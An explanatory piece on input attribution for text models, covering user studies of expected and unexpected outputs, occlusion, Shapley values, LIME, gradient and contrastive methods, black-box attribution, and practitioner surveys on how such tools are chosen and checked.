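If surprise leads people to ask contrastive questions, contrastive answers should satisfy them. Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill tested this with a text classifier in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021). They showed 181 participants the classifier's outputs, each with an explanation. Factual explanations gave the reasons for the output. What Riveiro and Thill call counterfactual explanations were contrastive and explained why the classifier had produced one output instead of another. The researchers predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual ones would suit unexpected outputs.

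As predicted, factual explanations suited outputs that matched people's expectations. The prediction did not hold for unexpected outputs, where neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed appropriate, although the counterfactual ones appeared to contain at least some of what people needed. The measures included understanding of the system and satisfaction with the explanation, according to the slides *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024).

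In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people what explanations they wanted in scenarios about a text classifier. One group chose from a multiple-choice list, and a second group, of 55 people, answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation, and the rest preferred a factual account of which input features had led to the output. When the output did not match expectations, the multiple-choice group disagreed about what they wanted, while the free-text group leaned slightly towards a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings produced the output.

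A highlighted message, the usual display for input attribution, is a factual explanation, so these results imply that it suits the outputs people are least likely to ask about. A contrastive highlight is closer to the question a surprised person asks, but it still doesn't explain how the classifier works. Riveiro's slides tentatively suggest that people might want that explanation first because they may need to learn the basics of a system before a contrast is useful. If so, an experienced developer might get more from a contrastive score than a newcomer, but neither experiment tested developers with a fault to repair. The difference between the multiple-choice and free-text answers also shows how much the result depends on the question format.

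A system that could give the right kind of explanation would still need to know what the user had expected. Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* describes a project on this problem that Riveiro now leads. The project's case studies involve clinicians and teachers who use AI support.

### Requests without a surprise

Unexpected behaviour prompts only some requests for explanation. A client or regulator may ask for a justification before the model has done anything odd. One data scientist told Dhaini and colleagues that explainability was "a definite requirement" in a medical project, where users wanted to see which features the model used to make decisions. The same person had found explanation methods helpful for understanding why a model accepted or rejected insurance claims. An insurer may have to give reasons for a rejection even when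 its staff expected it.

Planning can also prompt questions, whether or not the model has behaved unexpectedly. One designer in the summariser exercise asked, "what type of article length is this suitable for?" to find out when to switch the feature off. Others wanted to tell users how the summariser worked.

Some of these requests may still involve someone else's surprise. The IBM practitioners in the previous section reported that users often asked "why" after a surprising result, and a company may prepare explanations because it expects such questions. A customer whose claim fails may be surprised by a decision that the insurer considers routine. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out that people can also judge an event abnormal because it breaks an ethical or social norm. An auditor who knows that a filter regularly holds back messages from blind customers may not be surprised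 by the next case, but will still ask why the filter treats them differently.

Miller defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good. Such an account does not have to describe how the system reached the decision, which is what a surprised developer needs to know.

### Faults that surprise nobody

A team that investigates only surprising outputs will miss correct outputs that the model reached for bad reasons. Suppose a customer sends real abuse through the help desk's complaints form and the filter holds the message. The team expected this, so nobody asks why it happened. But the filter may again have relied on the form's footer and very little on the abuse itself. The team could go on counting such messages as successes until someone removes the footer and the filter starts to let abuse through.

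People with weak expectations can also miss ordinary errors. Software can help, such as CHIVE, a pipeline that automatically searches for unexpected behaviour. But anyone who checked only the labels would not find the abuse filter's correct decisions unexpected.

The team can find such faults only by examining some outputs it agrees with. It could draw a random sample of messages the filter correctly held, delete the footer from each and run the filter again. If the filter had relied on the footer in 5% of its correct decisions, a sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. Most of the checks would find nothing, so they are easy to postpone when customers are already complaining about plainly wrong outputs.

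## How do attribution methods score the parts of an input?

The help desk's developer used a simple attribution method when they deleted the form's footer. The abuse score fell from 0.91 to 0.12, so the footer's score is 0.91 − 0.12 = +0.79. Other methods run more versions of the message, combine the results differently, or leave the message unchanged and use the model's internal calculations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every method relies on assumptions, because each measures importance relative to choices such as what replaces a missing word. Two methods can therefore give the same word scores with opposite signs without either being wrong.

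Perturbation methods compare the output scores for different versions of the input, so they work on any model that returns a score. Gradient methods require access to the model's internals because they calculate how sensitive the score is to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. In most methods, parts that raised the score get positive attributions and parts that lowered it get negative ones.

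### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out or erasure, removes one part at a time:

occlusion score of a part = output score for the full input − output score without that part

An input with n parts takes n + 1 runs. The method also depends on what counts as removal. The developer deleted the footer but replaced "killed" with "broke", and deleting a part is a different test from replacing it. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, keep a word's place in the sentence but set the numbers that represent it to zero.

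Suppose a classifier rates how positive a product review is, from 0 to 1, and a customer writes "not bad". These scores are invented:

| Text | Positive score |
|---|---|
| No words | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 |

Removing "not" leaves "bad", which scores 0.10, so "not" gets 0.70 − 0.10 = +0.60. Removing "bad" leaves "not", which scores 0.40, so "bad" gets 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30. The two values add up to 0.90, although the phrase scores only 0.20 more than an empty text.

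Shapley values divide up exactly that 0.20. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. Applied to text, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time, and credits each word with the change in score when it arrives. The change depends on which words are already there, so the method averages over every possible order of arrival. (The words keep their usual places in the phrase, whichever arrives first.)

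| Order of arrival | Change due to "not" | Change due to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.70 − 0.10 = +0.60 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The averages add up to 0.20, as they should. "Bad" now has a negative score, whereas occlusion gave it a positive one. Occlusion tests "bad" only alongside "not", where it raises the score by helping to form a mild compliment. The Shapley value also counts the case where "bad" appears alone and lowers the score by 0.40, which is slightly more than it raises the score alongside "not".

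Occlusion is the right method for finding out what would happen if the customer deleted "bad" from this review, which would make the review's score 0.30 less positive. Shapley values are better for dividing the whole change from an empty text to the finished review between its words. Neither method's scores show how much depends on the combination of words. If the words' separate effects simply added up, "not bad" would score 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.40 = 0, so the remaining 0.70 comes from the combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers methods that score such interactions directly, though these methods have to consider pairs or larger groups of words.

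For any number of parts, the formula is:

Shapley score of part i = the sum, over every group S of the other parts, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [F(S and i) − F(S)]

Here F(S) is the output score when only the parts in S are present, s is the number of parts in S, and n is the number of parts in the input. The fraction is the chance that exactly the parts in S come before part i in a random order. In a three-word text, for example, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one of the other two words, and 1/3 when S contains both.

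Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular for explaining models under the name SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that give each part of the input a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have three properties together. First, the scores plus a starting value equal the model's output. Second, a part missing from the input gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other parts, that part's score does not fall.

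The proof applies only once F(S) has been defined, and for text that is the hard part. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over the values the missing parts might take, given the parts that remain. They then simplify the calculation by treating the parts as independent, but words in a sentence depend on each other. If "screen" is present and "reader" is missing, "protector" is a much more likely replacement than "Tuesday", but a method that assumes independence does not account for this.

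Computing exact Shapley values for n parts requires the output score for every combination of parts, which takes 2ⁿ runs, or 1,048,576 for twenty words. In practice, software samples some of the orders or combinations. Sampling random orders gives estimates that are correct on average, but halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead estimates all the scores at once by fitting a weighted sum to the sampled results, a technique from LIME.

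### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple one. For text, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
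4. Find the word scores whose sums best match the recorded outputs, and keep only a small number of words.

In symbols, LIME looks for word scores w that make this total as small as possible:

sum over copies z of: weight(z) × [F(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

Each z is 1 if the copy contains the word and 0 if it does not. The weight is exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks with distance. Word scores can be positive or negative. LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

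The weights can change the result considerably. Suppose LIME runs the model on all four versions of "not bad" and gives the full phrase a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1. The best fit gives "not" a score of +0.46 and "bad" +0.16. If all four versions have equal weight, the scores are +0.25 and −0.05, the same as the Shapley values. (With more than two words, equal weights no longer guarantee this.) As the weight of the empty text falls towards zero, the scores approach those from occlusion. The score a practitioner sees for "bad" therefore depends partly on the σ that somebody chose.

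LIME's simple model can also fit badly. With the unequal weights above, it predicts a score of 0.03 for an empty text, but the real score is 0.50. A sum of word scores also cannot represent a combination such as "not bad". Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can measure how well the simple model fits the sampled copies and show this to the user.

Kernel SHAP follows LIME's procedure but weights the copies so that the fit yields Shapley values. Copies that keep almost all or almost none of the words count most. In a ten-word text, a copy with a single word has 70 times the weight of a copy with five. The full and empty texts have infinite weight, so the fit must match the model's output on both exactly. The scores therefore add up to the difference between those two outputs.

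*Why Should I Trust You?* gives an example that resembles the help desk's fault. A classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. In the paper's tests, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies per explanation. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

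### Gradient methods

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The token's gradient is a list of the same length, and each entry is the rate at which the output score changes as the matching number in the embedding increases. Software computes the score in one forward pass through the model, then works backwards through the same calculation once to get the gradients for all the tokens, however many there are.

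The gradient norm turns a token's gradient into a single size:

gradient norm of a token = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

Here g₁ to g_d are the gradient's entries. Some tools take the square root of the sum of squares instead. Both versions discard the signs, so a high score shows that the output is sensitive to the token but not whether it raised or lowered the output.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding, x₁ to x_d, before adding up:

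gradient × input score of a token = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_d x_d

The gradient-times-input score can be positive or negative. It estimates how far the output score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the rate of change stayed the same throughout. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how that assumption fails, using a model with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives the input a score of 0 even though the output depends on nothing else.

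Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradients on the way:

integrated gradients score of one number = (its value − its baseline value) × average gradient between the baseline and the input

A token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding. In the one-input example, where the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the input's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

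The review can illustrate the difference between the two methods if each word has an imaginary dial that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). This formula reproduces the four scores, with N as the setting for "not" and B as the setting for "bad":

positive score = 0.50 − 0.10N − 0.40B + 0.70NB

With both dials at 1, the gradient for "bad" is −0.40 + 0.70 = +0.30, so gradient times input matches occlusion. Integrated gradients turns both dials up together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradients along the way. The gradient for "bad" rises steadily from −0.40 to +0.30, and the gradient for "not" rises from −0.10 to +0.60. Their averages, −0.05 for "bad" and +0.25 for "not", match the Shapley values.

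Attribution methods can score the same inputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. They consider the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the word "not" instead of an empty text, "bad" gets +0.30 and "not" gets nothing, because the comparison is now between "not" and "not bad". For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose embeddings are all zeros. No real text has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small ones, so zero can reasonably represent "no information". Software approximates the average by calculating the gradient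 at a limited number of steps, usually 20 to 300. The researchers advise developers to check that the scores roughly add up to the difference between the output scores for the input and the baseline, and to use more steps if they don't.

| Method | Access to the model | Cost of one explanation | What represents absence | Signed scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Inputs and output scores | One run per part, plus one | A deletion or replacement | Yes |
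| LIME | Inputs and output scores | One run per sampled copy | A deletion or replacement | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | Inputs and output scores | 2ⁿ runs for n parts | A deletion, a replacement or an average over replacements | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP | Inputs and output scores | One run per sampled combination, or more if it averages over replacements | The same choices as for exact Shapley values | Yes |
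| Gradient norm | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Nothing | No |
| Gradient × input | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | An embedding of zeros, by implication | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | A chosen baseline | Yes |

### Scoring a reply that the model has written

All these methods need a number to attribute. A classifier supplies one, but a generative model's reply is text. The usual solution is to treat the reply as fixed and calculate how probable the model finds it. The model reads the prompt and gives a probability for the reply's first token, then reads the prompt and that first token and gives a probability for the second, and so on. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. For a 200-token reply in which every token has a probability of 0.8, that is about 0.00000000000000000004,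 so software adds logarithms instead:

log P(reply | prompt) = the sum, over the reply's tokens, of log P(token | prompt and earlier reply tokens)

Suppose the help desk uses an LLM to draft answers. The prompt contains an instruction to reply in two words, the policy sentence "We refund duplicate charges", and a customer's message. The model writes "Refund approved." A developer then removes the policy sentence and recomputes the probability the model assigns to the same reply. The probabilities in this example are invented.

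| Token in the reply | Full prompt | Without the policy sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "approved" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Full stop | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whole reply | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| Logarithm of the whole | −1.02 | −3.32 |

The policy sentence gets an occlusion score of −1.02 − (−3.32) = +2.30. All of it comes from the word "approved" in the reply, which developers can't see from a single score for the whole reply. They can instead attribute each output token separately, as Sundararajan and colleagues did in 2017 with a system that translated English into German. Integrated gradients linked "Morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and".

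*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the task as scoring each unit of context, such as a retrieved document or an earlier turn of a conversation, for its contribution to the reply. According to *TracLLM* (2025), LIME can do this by repeatedly keeping a random selection of the context passages and recording the probability of the original reply, then fitting a score for each passage. ContextCite does the same but gives every selection equal weight. *TracLLM* reports that this approach did not perform best at tracing the outputs of models with long contexts.

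Gradient methods work with a fixed reply as well. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets the user select any words of the reply. The tool scores every earlier token by gradient norm or gradient times input, using a single call to the model, then adds up the scores within each word or sentence. The earlier tokens include any part of the reply that comes before the selected words, so if the model had written out its reasoning before "Refund approved", that reasoning could receive most of the credit and the prompt little.

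*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* proposes a different way to remove a prompt token. The prompt keeps its length, but the method averages the reply's probability over all the tokens that could have stood in that position, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. The token's score is the logarithm of this ratio:

P(reply | full prompt) ÷ P(reply | prompt with that token unknown)

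This avoids the broken sentences that deletion can create. It requires the model's probabilities for tokens the developer chooses. Those probabilities are easy to get from a model running on the team's own machines, but not from a chatbot or a supplier's API.

A developer can also remove part of the prompt and have the model write a new reply. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) describes one such method, which leaves out or replaces words in the prompt, generates a reply to each version and measures how far the new replies differ from the original.

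Generating a new reply can give a different result from scoring a fixed one. Suppose the developer removes the instruction to keep to two words, and the probability of "Refund" as the first token falls from 0.80 to 0.08. The instruction then scores +2.30, the same as the policy sentence. But the new reply might be "We have approved your refund", which means the same to the customer. If the developer removes the policy sentence instead, the customer might not get the money. Fixed-reply scores measure how much each part of the prompt supported the exact wording of the reply, but they cannot show what the model would have written without that part.

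### Scores for one output rather than another

A contrastive score compares the fact (the model's output) with a foil, which separates the policy sentence from the instruction. For occlusion, the formula is:

contrastive score of a part = fall in the fact's score when the part is removed − fall in the foil's score when the part is removed

In the help desk's router, with billing as the foil, the sentence about the app gets only +0.1 and the frozen screen gets +1.5.

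The same calculation works for the drafted reply, with "Refund declined." as the foil. Suppose "declined" has a probability of 0.10 with the full prompt and 0.40 without the policy sentence. The policy sentence made "approved" ten times as likely and "declined" a quarter as likely, so its contrastive score is log 10 + log 4 = 2.30 + 1.39 = +3.69. Both replies begin with "Refund", so the instruction to keep to two words raised their probabilities by the same factor, and its contrastive score is 0.

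Gradient methods can explain why a model predicted one word rather than another, called the foil, by using the difference between the two words' output scores as their target. Yin and Neubig developed contrastive versions of the gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure for language models. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continued the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Plain gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit it equally well. In the contrastive explanations, "dog" counts in favour of "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking".

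Yin and Neubig also tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on sentences where a rule of grammar determines the next word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the plural "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Overall, contrastive scores identified the deciding word better than plain scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The advantage was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. But a model can get the grammar right for some other reason, so a match with the rule is only indirect evidence of what the model used.

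Tenney and colleagues' tool lets a user type in an alternative reply and score how much each part of the prompt supports it. They describe this as a contrastive question, but the tool scores the alternative on its own instead of subtracting one reply's score from the other's. It can show which parts of the prompt support "Refund declined", but the instruction to keep to two words would again score highly.

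### What long prompts cost

Perturbation takes more computation on a long prompt because there are more parts to remove and the model has more text to read in each run. In a 2026 study, the prompts for one set of agent tasks averaged 12,374 tokens. Removing one token at a time from a prompt of that length takes 12,375 runs, in which the model reads about 153 million tokens in total. Dividing the prompt into 100 segments reduces this to 101 runs and about 1.2 million tokens, but the scores are coarser.

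*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists three earlier ways to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out scores. Caching reuses the model's calculations for the text before the removed part, which stay the same in a model that reads from left to right. It saves most when the removed part is near the end. Hierarchical attribution scores large sections and then divides only the important ones. The third way is to use a smaller proxy model to compute the scores. The paper works out how many model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores together, under an assumption about the model's stability.

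Hierarchical attribution can overlook parts of a section that counteract each other. Removing the phrase "not bad" lowers the review's score by only 0.20, less than removing either word alone does. A search that skips sections scoring under 0.25 would never examine the two words separately.

Gradient methods need far fewer runs, but the backward pass takes a lot of memory on long inputs. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, note that TransformerLens, a software package for studying models, limits Qwen3 models to 2,048 tokens by default. The 12,374-token agent prompts come from their study, which applied the AttnLRP method to Qwen3-4B, an open model. AttnLRP starts from the difference between two output scores and passes shares of it back through the model, layer by layer, until every input token has a share. A modified form of gradient times input does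 this in a single backward pass.

Tan and colleagues scored how much each part of the prompt contributed to the model's preference for a wrong token over a better one, so a positive score marks a part that pushed the model towards its mistake. They often couldn't find a suitable pair of tokens. At least two of four language models had to agree on where the output first went wrong, and a person had to confirm it. Substituting the better token had to put the model back on course, and the model had to prefer the wrong token by a clear margin. Of 300 failures on the agent tasks, 17% met these conditions, compared with about 20% on instruction-following and coding tasks and 41% on mathematics. Tan and colleagues say they could have relaxed the conditions, so these percentages are not limits on contrastive attribution in general. But many failures probably have no single wrong token. For example,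 an agent that misunderstands a request may write a sensible-looking plan in which every word follows from the one before.

### When a model returns only text

Teams that use another company's model often see only its written answers, not its gradients or probabilities, so they cannot score a fixed reply directly. They can change the prompt and generate a new answer, but a single new answer may differ from the first only by chance.

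*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) scores a prompt token by comparing groups of answers. The method replaces the token with one of similar meaning or use, then collects several answers to the original prompt and several to the edited one. Another model converts the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, so that "We suggest radiation therapy" and "Radiation therapy is suggested" count as nearly the same. The method then checks whether answers from different groups differ more than answers within a group do. It repeats this for several replacements and averages the results into a score and a p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a difference.

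In one example, the method showed that a model's answer to a legal question was sensitive to a person's name, which should have been irrelevant. The scores have no sign because they measure how much the answers changed, not the direction of the change. They measure the effect of swapping a word for a similar one, which may be small even if removing the word would change the answers considerably. The method also needs many answers. A 50-token prompt with five neighbours per token and 20 answers per neighbour requires 5,000 answers, plus 20 for the original prompt.

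*RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids most of those calls. The closed model generates its reply once. A smaller open model then calculates the probability of that reply for many versions of the prompt with parts masked, and a LIME-style fit turns these probabilities into scores for sentences or paragraphs. Because the probabilities come from the small model, the scores can be wrong about the closed model. For example, the closed model may have approved the refund because of the policy sentence, while the small model may assign "Refund approved" a high probability whenever a customer mentions a double charge. The scores would then understate the policy sentence's influence.

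In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a substitute on the closed model's answers. They collect prompts and replies from the model and train one network to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. They use that network to train a second one, the interpreter. It learns to select prompt sentences that fit a chosen sentence of the reply, while leaving behind sentences that fit it badly. A penalty discourages the interpreter from selecting too many. Once trained, it explains a new reply in one step without calling the closed model.

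The interpreter's final output is a yes or no for each prompt sentence, so it cannot show that a sentence made the reply less likely. The interpreter must be trained separately for each closed model, and a supplier's update to the model could make the interpreter out of date. Rezaee and colleagues describe their results as observational, not causal, because the interpreter learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which reply sentences. To check whether a selected sentence mattered, a team can delete it from the prompt and collect several new answers from the closed model.

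## Which attribution tools do practitioners choose, and how well do the tools serve them?

Practitioners who want to know which words influenced a text model mostly choose SHAP or LIME, the two best-known perturbation methods. Of the fifteen specialists Dhaini and colleagues asked, eight said they had used methods based on SHAP in their projects, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient methods such as integrated gradients. Their projects included models that detected hate speech, misinformation and signs of depression. Three specialists had also used something else, such as a decision tree (a classifier simple enough to follow step by step), mostly to get another type of explanation or to have something to compare with the first.

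According to the paper, all fifteen used SHAP, LIME or both. This can be right only if nobody used both, because the counts for the two methods, eight and seven, add up to fifteen. The researchers may have added up mentions instead of people. Still, both methods are clearly popular. In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies and also found that they often used SHAP and LIME. These practitioners' work was not limited to text.

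Most of the projects the fifteen specialists described involved classification, which suits these methods, so the counts are weak evidence of what people do when a model writes a reply. The interviews ended in September 2024, and Dhaini and colleagues expected practitioners who adopted LLMs to move from SHAP and LIME to methods made for larger models.

### Convenience and popularity

A more recent survey covers a wider range of methods and includes projects that used data other than text. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked researchers and practitioners to describe a recent project that involved an explanation method. They received 43 responses and set aside nine from people who used only models interpretable by design. Of the remaining 34 respondents, 24 worked at universities and six in industry.

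Input attribution was the most common choice, used by 24 of the 34 respondents (70.6%). Ten used the next most common class, which explains a model through human-readable concepts. But respondents named 16 different attribution techniques in 24 mentions, so at least half of the techniques were mentioned only once. The specialists who worked with text concentrated on two methods, perhaps because they had similar tasks.

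Researchers have been putting more effort into other kinds of explanation than into attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences. Only 18% were mainly about attribution, and 31% were about concept-based explanations. About 77% mainly proposed a new method, and 11% included a user study. The model's answers matched the team's own in 88% of a sample of 25, so the percentages are approximate. Even so, someone choosing a tool can find many new methods but little evidence about how well people work with them.

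Respondents could give several reasons for their choice. Eighteen (52.9%) said that the method was easy to implement or had good documentation, 16 (47.1%) said that it was popular, and 10 (29.4%) cited rigorous research and testing. Convenience and popularity have little to do with whether the scores help answer the practitioner's question. A developer who wants to know what would happen if a customer left out one sentence needs occlusion, which takes a few lines of code, but could easily install SHAP instead because it is popular. Both reasons still have some merit, since practitioners need a method they can install, and a widely used package is more likely to have had its bugs reported.

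Eight respondents said they had not known which method to choose, and nine had been unsure how to set the method's parameters. In LIME, for example, the weighting of the altered copies can change the sign of a word's score, as it did for "bad" in "not bad". When a package has a default weighting, many users may never learn that there was a choice to make.

### Cost, upkeep and larger models

Eleven of the fifteen specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said their explanation methods were not sufficient for their goals, while the other four said they were. The researchers then asked what made explanation methods hard to adopt, and drew mainly on answers from industry.

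Several obstacles were practical. Explanations were slow because they took a lot of computation and memory. If the help desk's abuse filter takes 20 milliseconds to score a message, and LIME runs it on 500 altered copies one after another, a single explanation takes ten seconds. A developer investigating one complaint can wait that long, but a support agent with a queue of held messages probably can't. Explaining all 10,000 messages the company might receive in a day would take five million extra runs of the filter.

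Some specialists had trouble because nobody maintained the software packages they relied on. An explanation package has to work with the model's code and with the program that splits text into tokens, so it can break when either changes. Existing packages also covered only a fixed set of classification tasks. Interviewees wanted maintainers to add other tasks, such as text generation, and some hoped for a shared platform for explanation methods, similar to Hugging Face, a website where people publish models and datasets.

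Larger models made these problems worse. Interviewees considered their usual methods infeasible for models like ChatGPT, and Dhaini and colleagues write that SHAP and LIME are not directly applicable to LLMs because of the computation and memory they need. This claim is too general, because scoring whole sentences or documents takes far fewer runs than scoring tokens. For teams that receive only text from a supplier's API, limited access to the model may be a bigger obstacle than computation or memory. The researchers suggested asking whether a task needs an LLM at all. For example, a small classifier may be enough to route help-desk messages, and the team could explain its decisions with established tools.

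Choosing a model that is interpretable by design avoids some of this work, but interviewees said that such models often perform worse. This trade-off bothered them less in low-stakes projects, where they could put performance first, than in medicine and law, where they needed both performance and interpretability.

Other difficulties had less to do with the software. Specialists found it harder to get good explanations for models that worked with languages other than English, and blamed a shortage of large, high-quality datasets. They also lacked knowledge of the fields their models served. For example, if a tool explains a decision about a medical text by highlighting the name of a drug, an engineer may not know whether a doctor would consider it relevant. Some industry interviewees were also unsure what new regulations such as the EU's AI Act required of them, which made it hard to decide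 whether any method was good enough.

### Nobody agrees on how to check a score

Many of the specialists had trouble judging whether an explanation was good. They had no agreed measures or benchmarks for comparing methods, and few datasets in which people had marked the correct explanation. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents (44.1%) said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. The same number found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. These were the two most common difficulties.

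Some interviewees proposed collecting more datasets with human-marked explanations to use as the correct answers. Comparing a tool's output with these explanations would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, as does any comparison with human highlights.

The survey respondents used a mixture of checks, and could name more than one.

| How respondents checked whether explanations were correct | Respondents |
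|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 (38.2%) |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 (35.3%) |
| Ran a user study | 4 (11.8%) |
| Did not check, but assumed they were correct because they matched expectations | 5 (14.7%) |
| Did not check, and were not sure they were correct | 3 (8.8%) |

The last two rows together make up the 23.5% who did not evaluate faithfulness. The five who relied on their expectations are the more worrying group, because people have no reason to look further when an explanation matches what they expect. The most common check, comparing the explanation with expert judgement, has a similar weakness. An expert can judge whether a model ought to rely on a symptom or a phrase, but usually can't tell whether it does. If the explanation conflicts with the expert's judgement, either the explanation is unfaithful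 or the model has learned something wrong, and the comparison alone can't show which.

A quantitative measure of faithfulness would help practitioners choose between explanation methods if they knew which measure to use. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which covers models that classify tabular data, points out that there are many such measures and that this leaves users unsure how to proceed.

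### Why the survey was more positive than the interviews

Despite these problems, 15 of the 34 survey respondents (44.1%) said the method had helped significantly with their goals, and another 11 (32.4%) said it had helped moderately. Five chose "slightly", one chose "not at all" and two said the question did not apply. This seems to contradict the interviews, in which 11 of the 15 interviewees called their methods insufficient.

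Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, because a method can help without being sufficient. LIME might save a developer a week's work by leading them to the footer on the web form, yet be too slow to run on every message and too confusing to show to customers. That developer could truthfully tell Moshkovitz and colleagues that LIME had helped significantly and tell Dhaini and colleagues that it was not sufficient. If we assume that only the respondents who chose "significantly" would have called their method sufficient, the figures to compare are 44% of 34 people and 27% of 15. A gap that size could easily arise by chance in such small samples.

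The two groups also did different work. Ten of the fifteen interviewees came from industry, where an explanation may have to satisfy a client or run inside a product. Most survey respondents were academics, who may count a project as successful if the explanation revealed a pattern in the data. The survey also asked about one recent project, while the interviewers asked about methods people used more generally. The survey's answers about usefulness cover every class of explanation, including concepts and counterfactuals, so the 44.1% is not a rating of input attribution alone.

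Participants in both studies had chosen to work with explanations and agreed to talk about them. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to recruit fifteen, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer their survey. Both studies probably missed people who tried a method once and gave up. The nine respondents whom Moshkovitz and colleagues set aside used interpretable models, so they could read the reasons for a prediction directly from the model. They were the most satisfied, with seven saying the models had helped significantly and two saying moderately, but nine people are too few for a firm comparison.

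Self-reported benefit has another weakness, which the survey's own authors mention. People can be enthusiastic about an explanation that they have misunderstood.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this by giving data scientists a dataset with known faults. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a table of 1994 US census records. A model used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. To create one of the faults, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as an analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions of high income then jumped at exactly 38.

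Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model, five using SHAP and six using InterpretML. InterpretML's model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a chart can show directly how the prediction varies with a feature such as age. Every participant received a tutorial and answered questions that pointed towards the faults.

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Four of the eleven questioned the jump at 38, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

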